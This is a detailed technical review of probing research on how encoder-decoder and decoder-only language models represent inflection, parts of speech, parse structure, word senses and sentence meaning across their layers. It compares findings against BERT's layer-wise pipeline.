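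Their other task was inference, tested on three sets of sentence pairs: SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. In one version, the probe has to place a sentence such as "A man is playing a guitar" closer to one that follows from it ("A man is making music") than to one that contradicts it ("A man is asleep"). Random guessing is right 50% of the time. On SNLI, the encoder-only models reached about 93% in their lower layers, and the T5-efficient models scored slightly lower at all depths. On MNLI, the encoder-only models did best in their middle layers, while T5-efficient and the decoder-only models did slightly worse and peaked in their upper layers. On ANLI, which is much harder, T5-efficient never scored above chance, though Llama and OPT consistently exceeded 60%. This version of the ANLI test had only 117 examples, so small differences mean little.

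In a stricter version, the probe sees one pair at a time and must give it a positive similarity score if the second sentence follows from the first and a negative one if it contradicts the first. The decoder-only models did best here, scoring up to 86% on MNLI. T5's encoder therefore matches the best encoder-only models only on similarity, and only at its last layer. The high SNLI scores in low layers suggest that single words are often enough to find the answer. Nikolaev and Padó also suspect that word-level cues explain some of the differences between the tasks.

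### Word forms in mT5

Li and Subramani tested the multilingual model mT5-base. They report results for one stack of 12 layers, presumably the encoder. The linear probe predicted a word's lexeme with the following accuracy, in percent.

| Language | Layer 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.8 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| Chinese | 84.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 |
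| French | 65.6 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| German | 65.0 | 79.6 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| Russian | 48.0 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Turkish | 79.2 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

In English, the lexeme becomes harder to recover with depth, much as in BERT-base, where accuracy falls from 85.8% to 50.7%. In the other five languages, it first becomes easier to recover, probably because the probe reads only the last piece of a split word. At layer 0 that piece may be just an ending, and attention then adds information from the rest of the word.

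The linear probe's accuracy on inflection is more stable, staying between 88% and 97% in all six languages from a quarter of the way up the layers. In English, selectivity for inflection rises from 0.23 at layer 0 to 0.53 at the last layer. Accuracy on the real labels changes by only a few points, so most of the rise comes from lower accuracy on the control task, as word identity becomes harder to recover. Selectivity for English lexemes stays below 0.07, as expected for a task that is close to looking up each word's lexeme.

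With the nonlinear probe, however, accuracy on mT5's lexemes rises by 3 to 7 points in every language between 75% depth and the last layer, while it falls in every other model Li and Subramani tested. This may be because the encoder keeps word identity available for the decoder, while the last layers of other models shift towards predicting words. But the final rescaling could also make the nonlinear probe easier to train, and accuracy does not rise with the linear probe, whose weights come directly from a formula.

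Dang, Raviv and Galke (2025), also cited by Li and Subramani, compared mT5 with ByT5, a version that reads bytes instead of word pieces. Linear classifiers predicted grammatical features of words as well as nonlinear ones did. How a model splits words mattered a good deal, especially in languages with many word forms.

### What reaches the end of BART's encoder

BART is another encoder-decoder model, trained to restore damaged text. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) asked whether BART's encoder preserves sentence structure even on tasks where the whole model fails.

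They used COGS, a set of artificial English sentences that a model has to translate into logical formulas. Most of its tests put familiar words into familiar structures in new combinations, but three require new structures. In one, the training sentences attach prepositional phrases only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test sentences attach them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The test sentences in the other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

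Yao and Koller then froze the pretrained encoder and trained probes on its final vectors to label constituents and semantic roles. They trained one set of probes only on the original training sentences, and another on those plus 60% of the sentences from the generalization tests, so that the structures in those tests would not be new to the probes. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the probe got every label right.

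| | Phrase moved to subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases | Familiar structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART writes the formula | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| BART writes the syntax tree | 0 | 9 | 22 | 99 |
| Role probe, extended training | 82 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Role probe, original training | 0 | 5 | 27 | 94 |
| Role probe, random vectors, extended training | 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Constituent probe, extended training | 85 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
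| Constituent probe, original training | 0 | 0 | 7 | 92 |
| Constituent probe, random vectors, extended training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

When trained for longer, the probes recover most of the structure from BART's encoder. The constituent probe gives clearer evidence than the role probe because it nearly always fails on random vectors. Even with random vectors, the role probe is right on 65% of the sentences with deeper prepositional phrases, so those sentences are partly predictable without BART.

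Yao and Koller concluded that the encoder captures the necessary information but the decoder cannot learn to use it for new structures. BART barely improved when its input included the correct syntax tree, scoring 0%, 5% and 8% on the three hard tests. T5 also failed these tests, scoring 0%, 0% and 9%, but Yao and Koller did not probe its encoder. The problem may not be specific to decoders, because probes trained only on the original sentences failed on the new structures almost as badly as BART did. Yao and Koller probed only the encoder's final output, so their results don't show at which layer the structure becomes recoverable.

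### What to ask of a decoder

A decoder layer has one more step than an encoder layer. Between self-attention and the feed-forward step, it adds information from the encoder's final vectors, $H$. With normalization left out, and with $a_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after self-attention, this cross-attention step is

$$c_i^l = a_i^l + \mathrm{CrossAttn}^l(a_i^l, H)$$

Suppose a decoder has written "Marie Curie was born in" and is about to write "Warsaw". A researcher could train a probe at this position to predict the part of speech of "in", the token the decoder has just read, or of "Warsaw", the next token. They could also probe only a layer's cross-attention output to find out what that layer takes from the input text. Accuracy may peak at different depths for these probes, so a decoder has no single layer-by-layer profile for parts of speech.

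Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, probed for the token about to be written. Their models had six encoder layers and six decoder layers in a design based on T5's, and they trained them from scratch to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. Since no annotated data existed for this purpose, they ran automatic taggers on the summaries to get labels. The F1 scores for the decoder of the ordinary transformer, on a scale from 0 to 100, were these:

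| Label of the next token or span | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 58.4 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| Dependency label | 78.1 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Semantic role | 78.2 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Entity type | 59.7 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.3 |

Parts of speech are easiest to recover from the decoder's last layer, whereas in BERT probing accuracy for them peaks early. The difference makes sense because a probe on BERT can get most tags right from the word's embedding, but the decoder has not yet chosen the word and has to narrow down its choice layer by layer. Jiang and colleagues also interpret the rising scores as the model gradually settling on the next word's part of speech.

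Scores for dependency labels and semantic roles peak in the middle, at layers 4 and 3 respectively, but these tasks don't test prediction alone, because the probe also receives the vectors of a second word or phrase. If that second word or phrase comes later in the summary, the decoder has already read the word in question, and the later vectors may carry information about it. This could explain why both scores are already high at layer 1.

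Jiang and colleagues built the probes mainly to study their own variant of the transformer, which gives each token a "role" vector for structure and a "filler" vector for content. At layer 6, the role vectors alone scored 56.0 for parts of speech and 42.2 for entity types, which supports the intended division. But the filler vectors also encoded syntax, scoring 73.9 for parts of speech on their own, almost as much as the 74.5 for the two combined.

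These were small models trained on a single task, so their profile may not hold for a pretrained T5 decoder. Neither Nikolaev and Padó nor Li and Subramani measured how the encoding of parts of speech, dependencies, entities or coreference changes across the layers of T5's encoder. They also did not test FLAN-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, or T5Gemma, a newer encoder-decoder family built from decoder-only models.

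Waldis and colleagues introduced a suitable set of tests, the Holmes benchmark, in 2024. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) describes it as comparing models of different architectures and sizes by probing their internal representations. According to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), the shortened version of Holmes has nearly 200 datasets and includes constituents, semantic roles and coreference. Running those tests on every layer of T5's encoder and decoder would give a profile to compare with BERT's.

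## Do decoder-only models repeat BERT's order?

In "The old man the boats", "the old" is the subject and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew", but most readers take "man" for a noun until they reach "the boats". BERT can use "boats" to revise its vector for "man" at any layer. A decoder-only model's attention mask hides later words, so at every layer its vector for "man" is identical to the one in "The old man sat down". A probe on that vector has to give "man" the same part-of-speech tag in both sentences, so it gets one of them wrong.

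### How the mask limits a probe

Suppose a probe reads only the vector of the $i$-th word, $w_i$, and predicts a label $t$. In a decoder-only model, its accuracy at any layer $\ell$ has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t P(t \mid w_1, \dots, w_i)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of always choosing the most likely label given the words so far. For BERT, the whole sentence replaces $w_1, \dots, w_i$, so the limit is higher. The gap is probably small for English parts of speech, since sentences like the one about the boats are rare. It should be larger for entity types, because a decoder-only model's representation of "Washington" can't depend on whether "Post" comes next.

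The mask could also change the shape of a profile. When a label depends on later words, BERT may take several layers to encode it, which raises BERT's expected layer. In a decoder-only model, such a label never becomes predictable from the word's own vector, so these examples add no gain at any layer. The decoder-only model's profile could therefore look flatter or shallower than BERT's even if the two models handled everything else alike.

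The model can still represent "man" as a verb, but only at a later position, such as "boats" or the full stop. Some researchers, including Nikolaev and Padó, therefore probe the last token of the sentence. For labels that connect two words, the later word's vector can carry information about the earlier word, but not the other way round. This limits the structural probe, which predicts how many links separate two words in the parse tree. "The" and "man" are one link apart in "The old man sat down", where "the" attaches directly to "man". They are two links apart in "The old man the boats", where "the" attaches to "old" and "old" to "man". A decoder-only model has the same vectors for "the" and "man" in both sentences, so the probe predicts the same distance in both.

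The causal mask should interfere less with encoding inflection. Li and Subramani cite a study of 42 languages by Ács and colleagues, which found that the words before a target word were more informative about its grammatical features than the words after it. The models in that study could attend in both directions.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Twenty-one of the 25 models that Li and Subramani tested are decoder-only. The smallest have 124 million parameters, and the largest, Llama 3.1, has 8 billion. Their training texts range from 200 million to 18 trillion tokens. Six of the small ones, the Goldfish models, have the same design and amount of training text, but each was trained on a different language (English, Chinese, German, French, Russian or Turkish). The other models compared on languages besides English were the Qwen2.5 family and mT5.

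In the first layers, a linear probe predicted a word's lexeme with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0. Accuracy then fell with depth in both encoders and decoders. The steepest fall in English, from 0.9 to 0.3, was in DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder-only model, while accuracy stayed comparatively high in the deeper layers of Pythia 6.9B, a decoder-only model. This is weak evidence about architecture, because Pythia is about 16 times larger. BERT-base and GPT-2 small are a closer match, with 12 layers each and nearly the same number of parameters, and accuracy fell in both. The size of the fall also varied by language. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, whereas in the Russian models it was still 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of the network.

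A small neural probe was more accurate than the linear one, and its accuracy fell less in the deeper layers. The improvement was largest for BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. So the deeper layers still contain much of the word's identity, but in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly. Selectivity was near zero, which is nearly unavoidable for lexemes.

The linear probe identified inflection about equally well at every depth, scoring between 0.9 and 1.0 in English, German, French and Russian, and between 0.85 and 0.92 in Turkish, where a single word can carry a long chain of endings. The neural probe did no better, which suggests that the models encode inflection linearly throughout. In English, selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the probes' scores did not come only from memorised labels for individual words. Instruction-tuned versions of the models showed the same two patterns.

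The flat profile depends on the probe, however. Li and Subramani also trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their accuracy on inflection was only 0.65 to 0.90 and declined with depth. A decision tree tests one component of the vector at a time, so it does badly when the relevant information lies along a direction that mixes many components. If deeper layers spread inflection over more components, a forest's accuracy would fall while a linear probe's would barely change.

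Inflection is largely visible in the word itself. "Walked" is past tense or a participle in any sentence, and its embedding can record this before the first attention layer. Forms such as "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present tense, would better test what context adds, but Li and Subramani did not analyse them separately. Their result mainly shows that the models preserve information about inflection through dozens of layers, even as word identity becomes harder to read out.

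They also measured how many dimensions the vectors occupy at each layer by counting the directions needed to account for a given share of the variance. In one group of models, this number declined gradually with depth. In another, which includes GPT-2 and OLMo 2, one or two directions captured nearly all the variance in the middle layers. The inflection probes stayed accurate even in those layers. This is possible because a few components with very large values can dominate the variance while the rest of the vector still carries fine grammatical distinctions that a trained probe can detect.

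Besides reading inflection from the activations, Li and Subramani tried to change it with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push them towards some property, such as the plural. Li and Subramani concluded that inflection occupies compact subspaces that such vectors can shift. But they measured the shift by a probe's predictions, not by the words the model produced, so these tests don't establish that the model relies on those subspaces when it generates text. They also probed copies of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B saved at intervals during training, and found that the encoding of inflection stabilised early.

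### The version with eight tasks

The pipeline that Tenney and colleagues described in BERT does not include lexemes or inflection. An October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, addressed the pipeline directly. It reported results on eight English tasks and concluded that the order persists in modern models, with syntax in early layers, semantics and entities in middle layers, and discourse, such as coreference, in late layers.

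Li and Subramani published *Model Internal Sleuthing* in July 2026, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The published paper covers only lexemes and inflection, and all the figures above come from it. The eight-task result is the most direct answer to whether decoder-only models repeat BERT's order, and it shows that they do, at the coarse level of three regions. This result deserves less weight than the inflection results because the published paper omits it. Authors often drop results to give a paper a clearer focus, so the omission isn't a sign that the result was wrong.

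### Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, asked how Llama 3 8B organises parts of speech. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. In the type they used, an encoder scores every direction, keeps only the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector $x$ from what is left:

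$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The entries of $z$ are called latents. Llama's vectors have 4,096 components and the autoencoder has 131,072 latents, only a few of which are active for any one token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable, which single components of $x$ rarely do.

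For each of 17 parts of speech, Bondielli and colleagues trained a linear probe on the latents to separate that class from all others, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They ranked the latents by weight and kept the fewest top-ranked ones needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the class's words. At layer 30 of 32, the selections for all 17 classes together contained 498 latents. A probe restricted to these latents tagged 87% of words correctly, compared with 24% for a probe restricted to 498 random latents.

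No single latent stood for "noun" or "verb". Closed classes such as determiners generally needed smaller groups of latents than open classes such as nouns, but this may only be because English has so few determiners that a handful of latents for individual words would cover them. Some of the selected latents tracked position. When the researchers put "1." in front of their test sentences, several latents that had been active on the opening pronoun "I" became active on the "1" instead.

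They repeated the analysis near the bottom of the model and at its middle:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the pooled set | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Accuracy with the pooled set | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| F1, averaged over the classes | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Latents needed for prepositions and similar words | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents needed for common nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
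| Latents needed for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Distinctiveness is 1 if only the right group is active on a class's words and about 0.06 if all 17 groups are equally active on them. It doubles between layers 2 and 15, so the groups become more specific to their classes in the lower half of the model. Some of this change could come from differences between the autoencoders, since each layer has its own. Bondielli and colleagues describe the results as stable across layers, with individual classes changing which latents they rely on, and that is a fair description of accuracy.

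Accuracy had little room to change. Without any autoencoder, a probe on Llama's embeddings tagged 88% of words correctly, and one on layer 30 tagged 92%. When each word type was given a random label, accuracy on the latents was 54%, so memorised word forms account for much of the score but not all of it.

The choice of word piece may also put the upper layers at a disadvantage. Bondielli and colleagues represent a split word by its first piece because, they argue, the word's identity first becomes available there. In BERT, the first piece can draw on the rest of the word through attention, but Llama's mask prevents this. If the tokenizer splits "unbelievably" after "un", Llama's vector for "un" has no information at any layer about the ending that marks the word as an adverb. Li and Subramani avoid this problem by using the last piece.

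### How parse structure builds up

The studies discussed so far concern labels for single words. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to study the order in which a model assembles the parts of a parse tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the clause's large-scale structure, and the links within "the concert" and "a major stir" form its small-scale structure. A model might build the phrases first, the clause first, or both at once.

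The researchers applied cumulative scoring to structural probes, each of which predicts the whole syntax tree. They then counted correct links separately for the clause and each type of phrase, and computed an expected layer for each. They used 50,000 automatically parsed, single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

In both sizes of BERT, the clause had a higher expected layer than the phrases inside it for all four sentence patterns tested, so BERT builds its trees from the bottom up, at least on average. Liu and colleagues likewise found that higher constituents peak slightly later than lower ones.

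GPT-2 gave a different result. In the small and medium versions, the expected layers for the clause and its phrases were close together, which *Derivational Probing* interprets as building both in parallel. The paper puts these results in an appendix because the method is poorly suited to left-to-right models. The method tracks how a syntax tree forms across layers when the whole sentence is available, but GPT-2 also builds structure word by word. For example, the vectors for "the concert" are already final when GPT-2 processes "stir".

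GPT-2's causal mask could explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't show that it does. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in training task and training text, and even with the mask, the later word can attend to the earlier one in both kinds of link. It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models, since GPT-2 medium has only 24 layers and dates from 2019.

A further experiment linked the order of construction to BERT's errors. It used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", in which a noun that differs in number from the subject may mislead the model about the verb. BERT-base tended to fail when it linked subject and verb unusually early, and BERT-large when it did so unusually late. The paper suggests that there is a best time to assemble the clause. But the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences, and the deviations went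 in opposite directions, so the result is at most a reason to investigate further.

### Judging a sentence from its last token

*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear classifier at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to tell from the last token's representation whether a sentence was grammatical. The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". The study left out 26 sets that could already be solved well using averaged static word vectors.

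For each remaining set, they recorded the first layer whose score reached 99% of the maximum over all layers. On average, this took about 14 layers for syntax (a relative depth of 0.29), 16 for morphology (0.33) and 20 (0.42) for phenomena at the border of syntax and semantics, such as whether "himself" has a suitable antecedent. Scores fell slightly in later layers. Sets whose sentences had deeper parse trees for their length tended to need more layers, with a correlation of 0.58.

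Meaning-related phenomena come last, as in BERT. Morphology comes after syntax, which is surprising because Li and Subramani could read inflection from every layer. However, the two studies use "morphology" for different things. Most of BLiMP's morphology sets test agreement, as in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". To detect the error, a model has to compare the verb's number with the subject's, not just recognise that "disgusts" is singular. The measured depths also include the layers needed to move the information to the last token, where the probe can find it. The order of the phenomena at layers 14 and 16 is uncertain, because they are only two layers apart in a 48-layer model.

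A study of newer models places the peak higher. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed the last token in six decoder-only models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences and made ungrammatical copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe trained on these crude errors also worked on BLiMP and on sentences from the linguistics literature. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did, but separated plausible from implausible ones less well, so it seems to respond more to grammar than to plausibility.

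The middle layers generally gave the best results. But probes still did fairly well when Wang and colleagues gave them small random sets of vector components drawn from all layers together, which suggests that most layers carry some of the signal.

This need not contradict the first-third result for GPT-2 XL. Wang and colleagues report where a curve is highest, while He and colleagues report where it first comes within 1% of its maximum. Those two points can be many layers apart if the curve rises quickly and then stays nearly level.

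### Syntactic probes favour short links

Both of these studies test one judgment per sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that recovering the syntactic links between words in a large decoder-only model is harder. They trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, along with an extended version that also predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on a treebank and on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they controlled the distance between words and the depth of the structure.

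The probes were much better at links between neighbouring words than between distant ones. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the most deeply embedded links in the treebank, the trained probe did about as well as an untrained baseline that used plain distances between the model's vectors. Over the whole treebank, the probe was far more accurate than the baseline.

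The probes had particular trouble when a noun other than the subject was next to the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to attach "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong parses outnumbered right ones. The error was more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so that either could have been the subject.

Diego-Simón and colleagues report that this failure was somewhat milder in BERT-large, and suggest that its bidirectional attention is the reason. This is reasonable, because in a decoder-only model the vector for "mouse" can't change in response to the later verb, so only the vector for "moves" can adjust to put the two at the right distance, whereas in BERT both can adjust. But BERT-large also has a different training task and far fewer parameters than the other two models, and layer 16 is two-thirds of the way up BERT-large but only halfway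 up the others, so it's unknown how much of the difference comes from the attention mask.

Probe scores depended little on how predictable the words were. In the experiment by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, invented words lowered scores considerably. The two results are compatible because a model has learned the unexpected words but not the invented ones.

These results cover only one layer, so they don't show how syntax varies with depth, but they do affect how to read studies that measure this. Many dependencies in ordinary text join neighbouring words, so a curve labelled "syntax" for a large decoder-only model may mostly show where short dependencies become recoverable. Slobodkin and colleagues found that longer dependencies had higher expected layers in BERT. If the same holds in decoder-only models, probes that miss long dependencies will make syntax appear to be encoded in earlier layers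 than it is.

### When flat and ordered profiles disagree

The flat profiles come from inflection and parts of speech, and the ordered ones from tasks that relate several words. This difference in tasks explains much of the contrast, because plain accuracy on single-word labels is already close to its maximum at layer 0 and can barely rise in later layers.

The measure explains some of the remaining difference. The low expected layer that Tenney and colleagues reported for parts of speech in BERT leaves out the 89% of words tagged correctly at layer 0, which is close to the 88% for Llama's embeddings. An expected layer for Llama would likewise reflect only the gain of a few points between its embeddings and its upper layers, and could well be low. Llama's flat curve is therefore compatible with the early position in BERT, and the two may even describe the same behaviour.

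The parse-tree results are hard to explain this way, because *Derivational Probing* applied the same measure to both architectures and still found phrases before clauses in BERT and no clear order in GPT-2. For inflection, Li and Subramani used the same probes on encoders and decoders and found flat curves across the layers of both. The architectures differ on labels that depend on links between words, and the causal mask restricts what a vector can contain about those links. Comparing two models trained on the same text and task, one with the mask and one without, would show whether the mask causes the difference.

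Results on single-word labels can't show whether the whole pipeline carries over to decoder-only models. An order would have to appear in entities, semantic roles and coreference, where scores start further below their maximum and the model needs more context. Of the studies above, only the October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper tested these tasks in decoder-only models.

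## Where do decoder-only models represent meaning, and how separate is it from syntax?

A part-of-speech probe can label "bank" as a noun in both "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money" without using context, but telling the two senses apart takes context. So does recognising that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Probe results for meaning can therefore change more with depth than those for parts of speech and inflection, which are nearly flat across the layers of decoder-only models.

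### Word senses in Llama 2

*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (2024) tested the 32 layers of Llama 2 on the Word in Context benchmark. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. The researchers took the word's vector from each sentence and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity was above a threshold, the answer was "same sense". They fitted only this threshold, separately for each layer, on 638 items and tested it on 1,400 others.

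Vectors from one layer tend to cluster around a common direction, so even unrelated words can look similar. The researchers corrected for this by standardising the vectors across the samples. With the correction, the best layers were these:

| Model and input | Vector compared | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence given once | The shared word | 12 | 62.9% |
| Llama 2, sentence given twice | The shared word in the second copy | 7 | 68.4% |
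| Llama 2, sentence inside a prompt asking for the word's meaning | The last token of the prompt | 20 | 69.2% |
| BERT-large, sentence given once | The shared word | 22 | 71.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people score 80%. Without the correction, accuracy in the first two rows was lower and peaked at layers 6 and 8. The best layer depends on the set-up, but for Llama 2's vector for the word itself, it was always between layers 6 and 12.

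Repeating the sentence added 5.5 points, because the attention mask keeps each token from attending to later ones. In "the bank of the river", the first "bank" can attend only to "the", while the "bank" in a second copy can attend to "river" in the first.

In both settings, accuracy rose through the lower layers and then fell. This is probably because the model uses the vector at "bank" to predict the next word, "of", so the upper layers fill it with information about what comes next. The researchers checked this by using the token just before the shared word in the second copy. The model has already processed the sentence once, so it can predict "bank" from that token, and accuracy from this vector kept rising with depth. The prompt gave a similar rise, since the model predicts a one-word meaning at the prompt's last token. BERT predicts a masked word at that word's own position, which would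 explain why it does best near the top.

The contrast between neighbouring tokens is better evidence for this explanation than the contrast with BERT, because it compares tokens within a single model. However, it covers only that model and one language.

### Do the two senses merge again?

The upper layers may still encode a word's sense even if cosine similarity identifies it less accurately there. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between a word's vectors in two contexts, such as "mouse" in a sentence about a cat and in one about batteries. It grouped the layers of three models into early, middle and late.

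| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (means) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (medians) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (medians) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. Scott and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to each layer's vectors to show what they imply about the next word. The predictions for the two contexts kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. Scott and colleagues concluded that the late layers still carry the distinction, in a form that the angle between vectors understates.

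They supported this by moving a vector from one context into the other. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched the context the vector came from. But a late swap leaves almost no computation between the vector and the prediction, so a large effect was nearly guaranteed.

It is also uncertain how much of the distance reflects word sense. In one of the sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "bank" follows only "The", so none of the three models can have represented the riverbank sense at that word. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances in Llama (0.22 in the middle layers). But these sentences share all their words, so a stricter control would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

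A word's identity does not fade steadily as its meaning emerges, either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, dropped towards the middle, partly recovered later and fell again near the end. The paper cautions against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meanings.

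### Matching sentences for syntax or for meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni compared whole sentences. For *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, they collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words and gave each one three kinds of counterpart:

| Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | "We must carefully observe the rules" |
| Syntax twin: same sequence of parts of speech, different meaning | "We can barely see the stars" |
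| Paraphrase: same meaning, different structure | "The rules must be followed with care" |
| Translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish | "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" |

The 2,098 original sentences follow 96 part-of-speech templates, with at least five sentences per template. Averaging the vectors of sentences that share a template should cancel their different meanings and leave what they have in common. This average is the syntactic centroid, $S_i$. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's six translations should likewise cancel the differences between languages and leave the meaning. This average is the semantic centroid, $T_i$. Both averages exclude the original sentence, $X_i$.

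To remove syntax from a sentence, the researchers subtracted the part of its vector that points along the syntactic centroid:

$$X_i \perp S_i = X_i - \frac{X_i \cdot S_i}{|S_i|^2}\, S_i$$

For example, if $X_i$ is (3, 4) and the centroid $S_i$ is (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4, so the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to $S_i$. Removing meaning works the same way with $T_i$. Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler but misleading, because two sentences that contain little of the centroid would gain a new direction in common and look more alike.

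The measure of similarity compares neighbourhoods. Let $A$ be the set of original sentences and $B$ the set of their syntax twins. For each original $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j$ among the originals. Then rank all the twins by their distance from the twin of $i$, and look up the rank of the twin of $j$. If a layer arranges both sets in the same way, this rank will be low. With $r_{ij}$ for the rank and $N$ for the number of sentences, the similarity is

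$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

It is 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated and close to 1 if the nearest neighbours always agree. A value of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300 among 2,000 sentences, where chance would give about 1,000. So at 0.7 the arrangements are strongly similar, but their nearest neighbours are far from identical.

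Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence as a single vector, either by joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order, or by averaging them. They used the last six tokens for syntax and the last three for meaning.

### Two profiles in DeepSeek-V3

The main results come from DeepSeek-V3, a decoder-only model with 671 billion parameters. With joined tokens, the similarity between originals and their syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer. But similarity for paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly dropped only at the last layer.

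Averaging the tokens lowered the syntactic similarity, though it stayed above 0.4 throughout, and raised the similarity between paraphrases. This makes sense because twins have the same kinds of words in the same order, while paraphrases often express the same content in a different order. A study that used only one way of combining tokens could therefore overstate the strength of either syntax or meaning.

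Removing a sentence's own syntactic centroid greatly reduced syntactic similarity. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template, which generally reduced similarity less. With joined tokens, however, removing the random centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers, and they could not explain why. The evidence that the syntactic centroid captures a sentence's own syntax is therefore weaker for joined tokens in those layers. Removing the semantic centroid reduced the similarity between paraphrases most in the middle layers, and removing a random semantic centroid reduced it less.

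The two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones. Most of each vector lay outside both centroids, so they are far from dividing it completely into syntax and meaning.

The researchers also followed Pythia 6.9B through its training. The syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early on, and the semantic share grew later, so syntax came first in training as well, at least by this measure.

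### Does meaning depend on syntax more than the reverse?

Removing the semantic centroid barely changed the similarity between syntax twins. But removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing a random syntactic centroid did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence keeps its grammatical structure without its meaning, but that without syntax it may lose information such as each noun's position relative to the verb. They say their results are compatible with the view, long held by some linguists, that syntax is an autonomous module of language.

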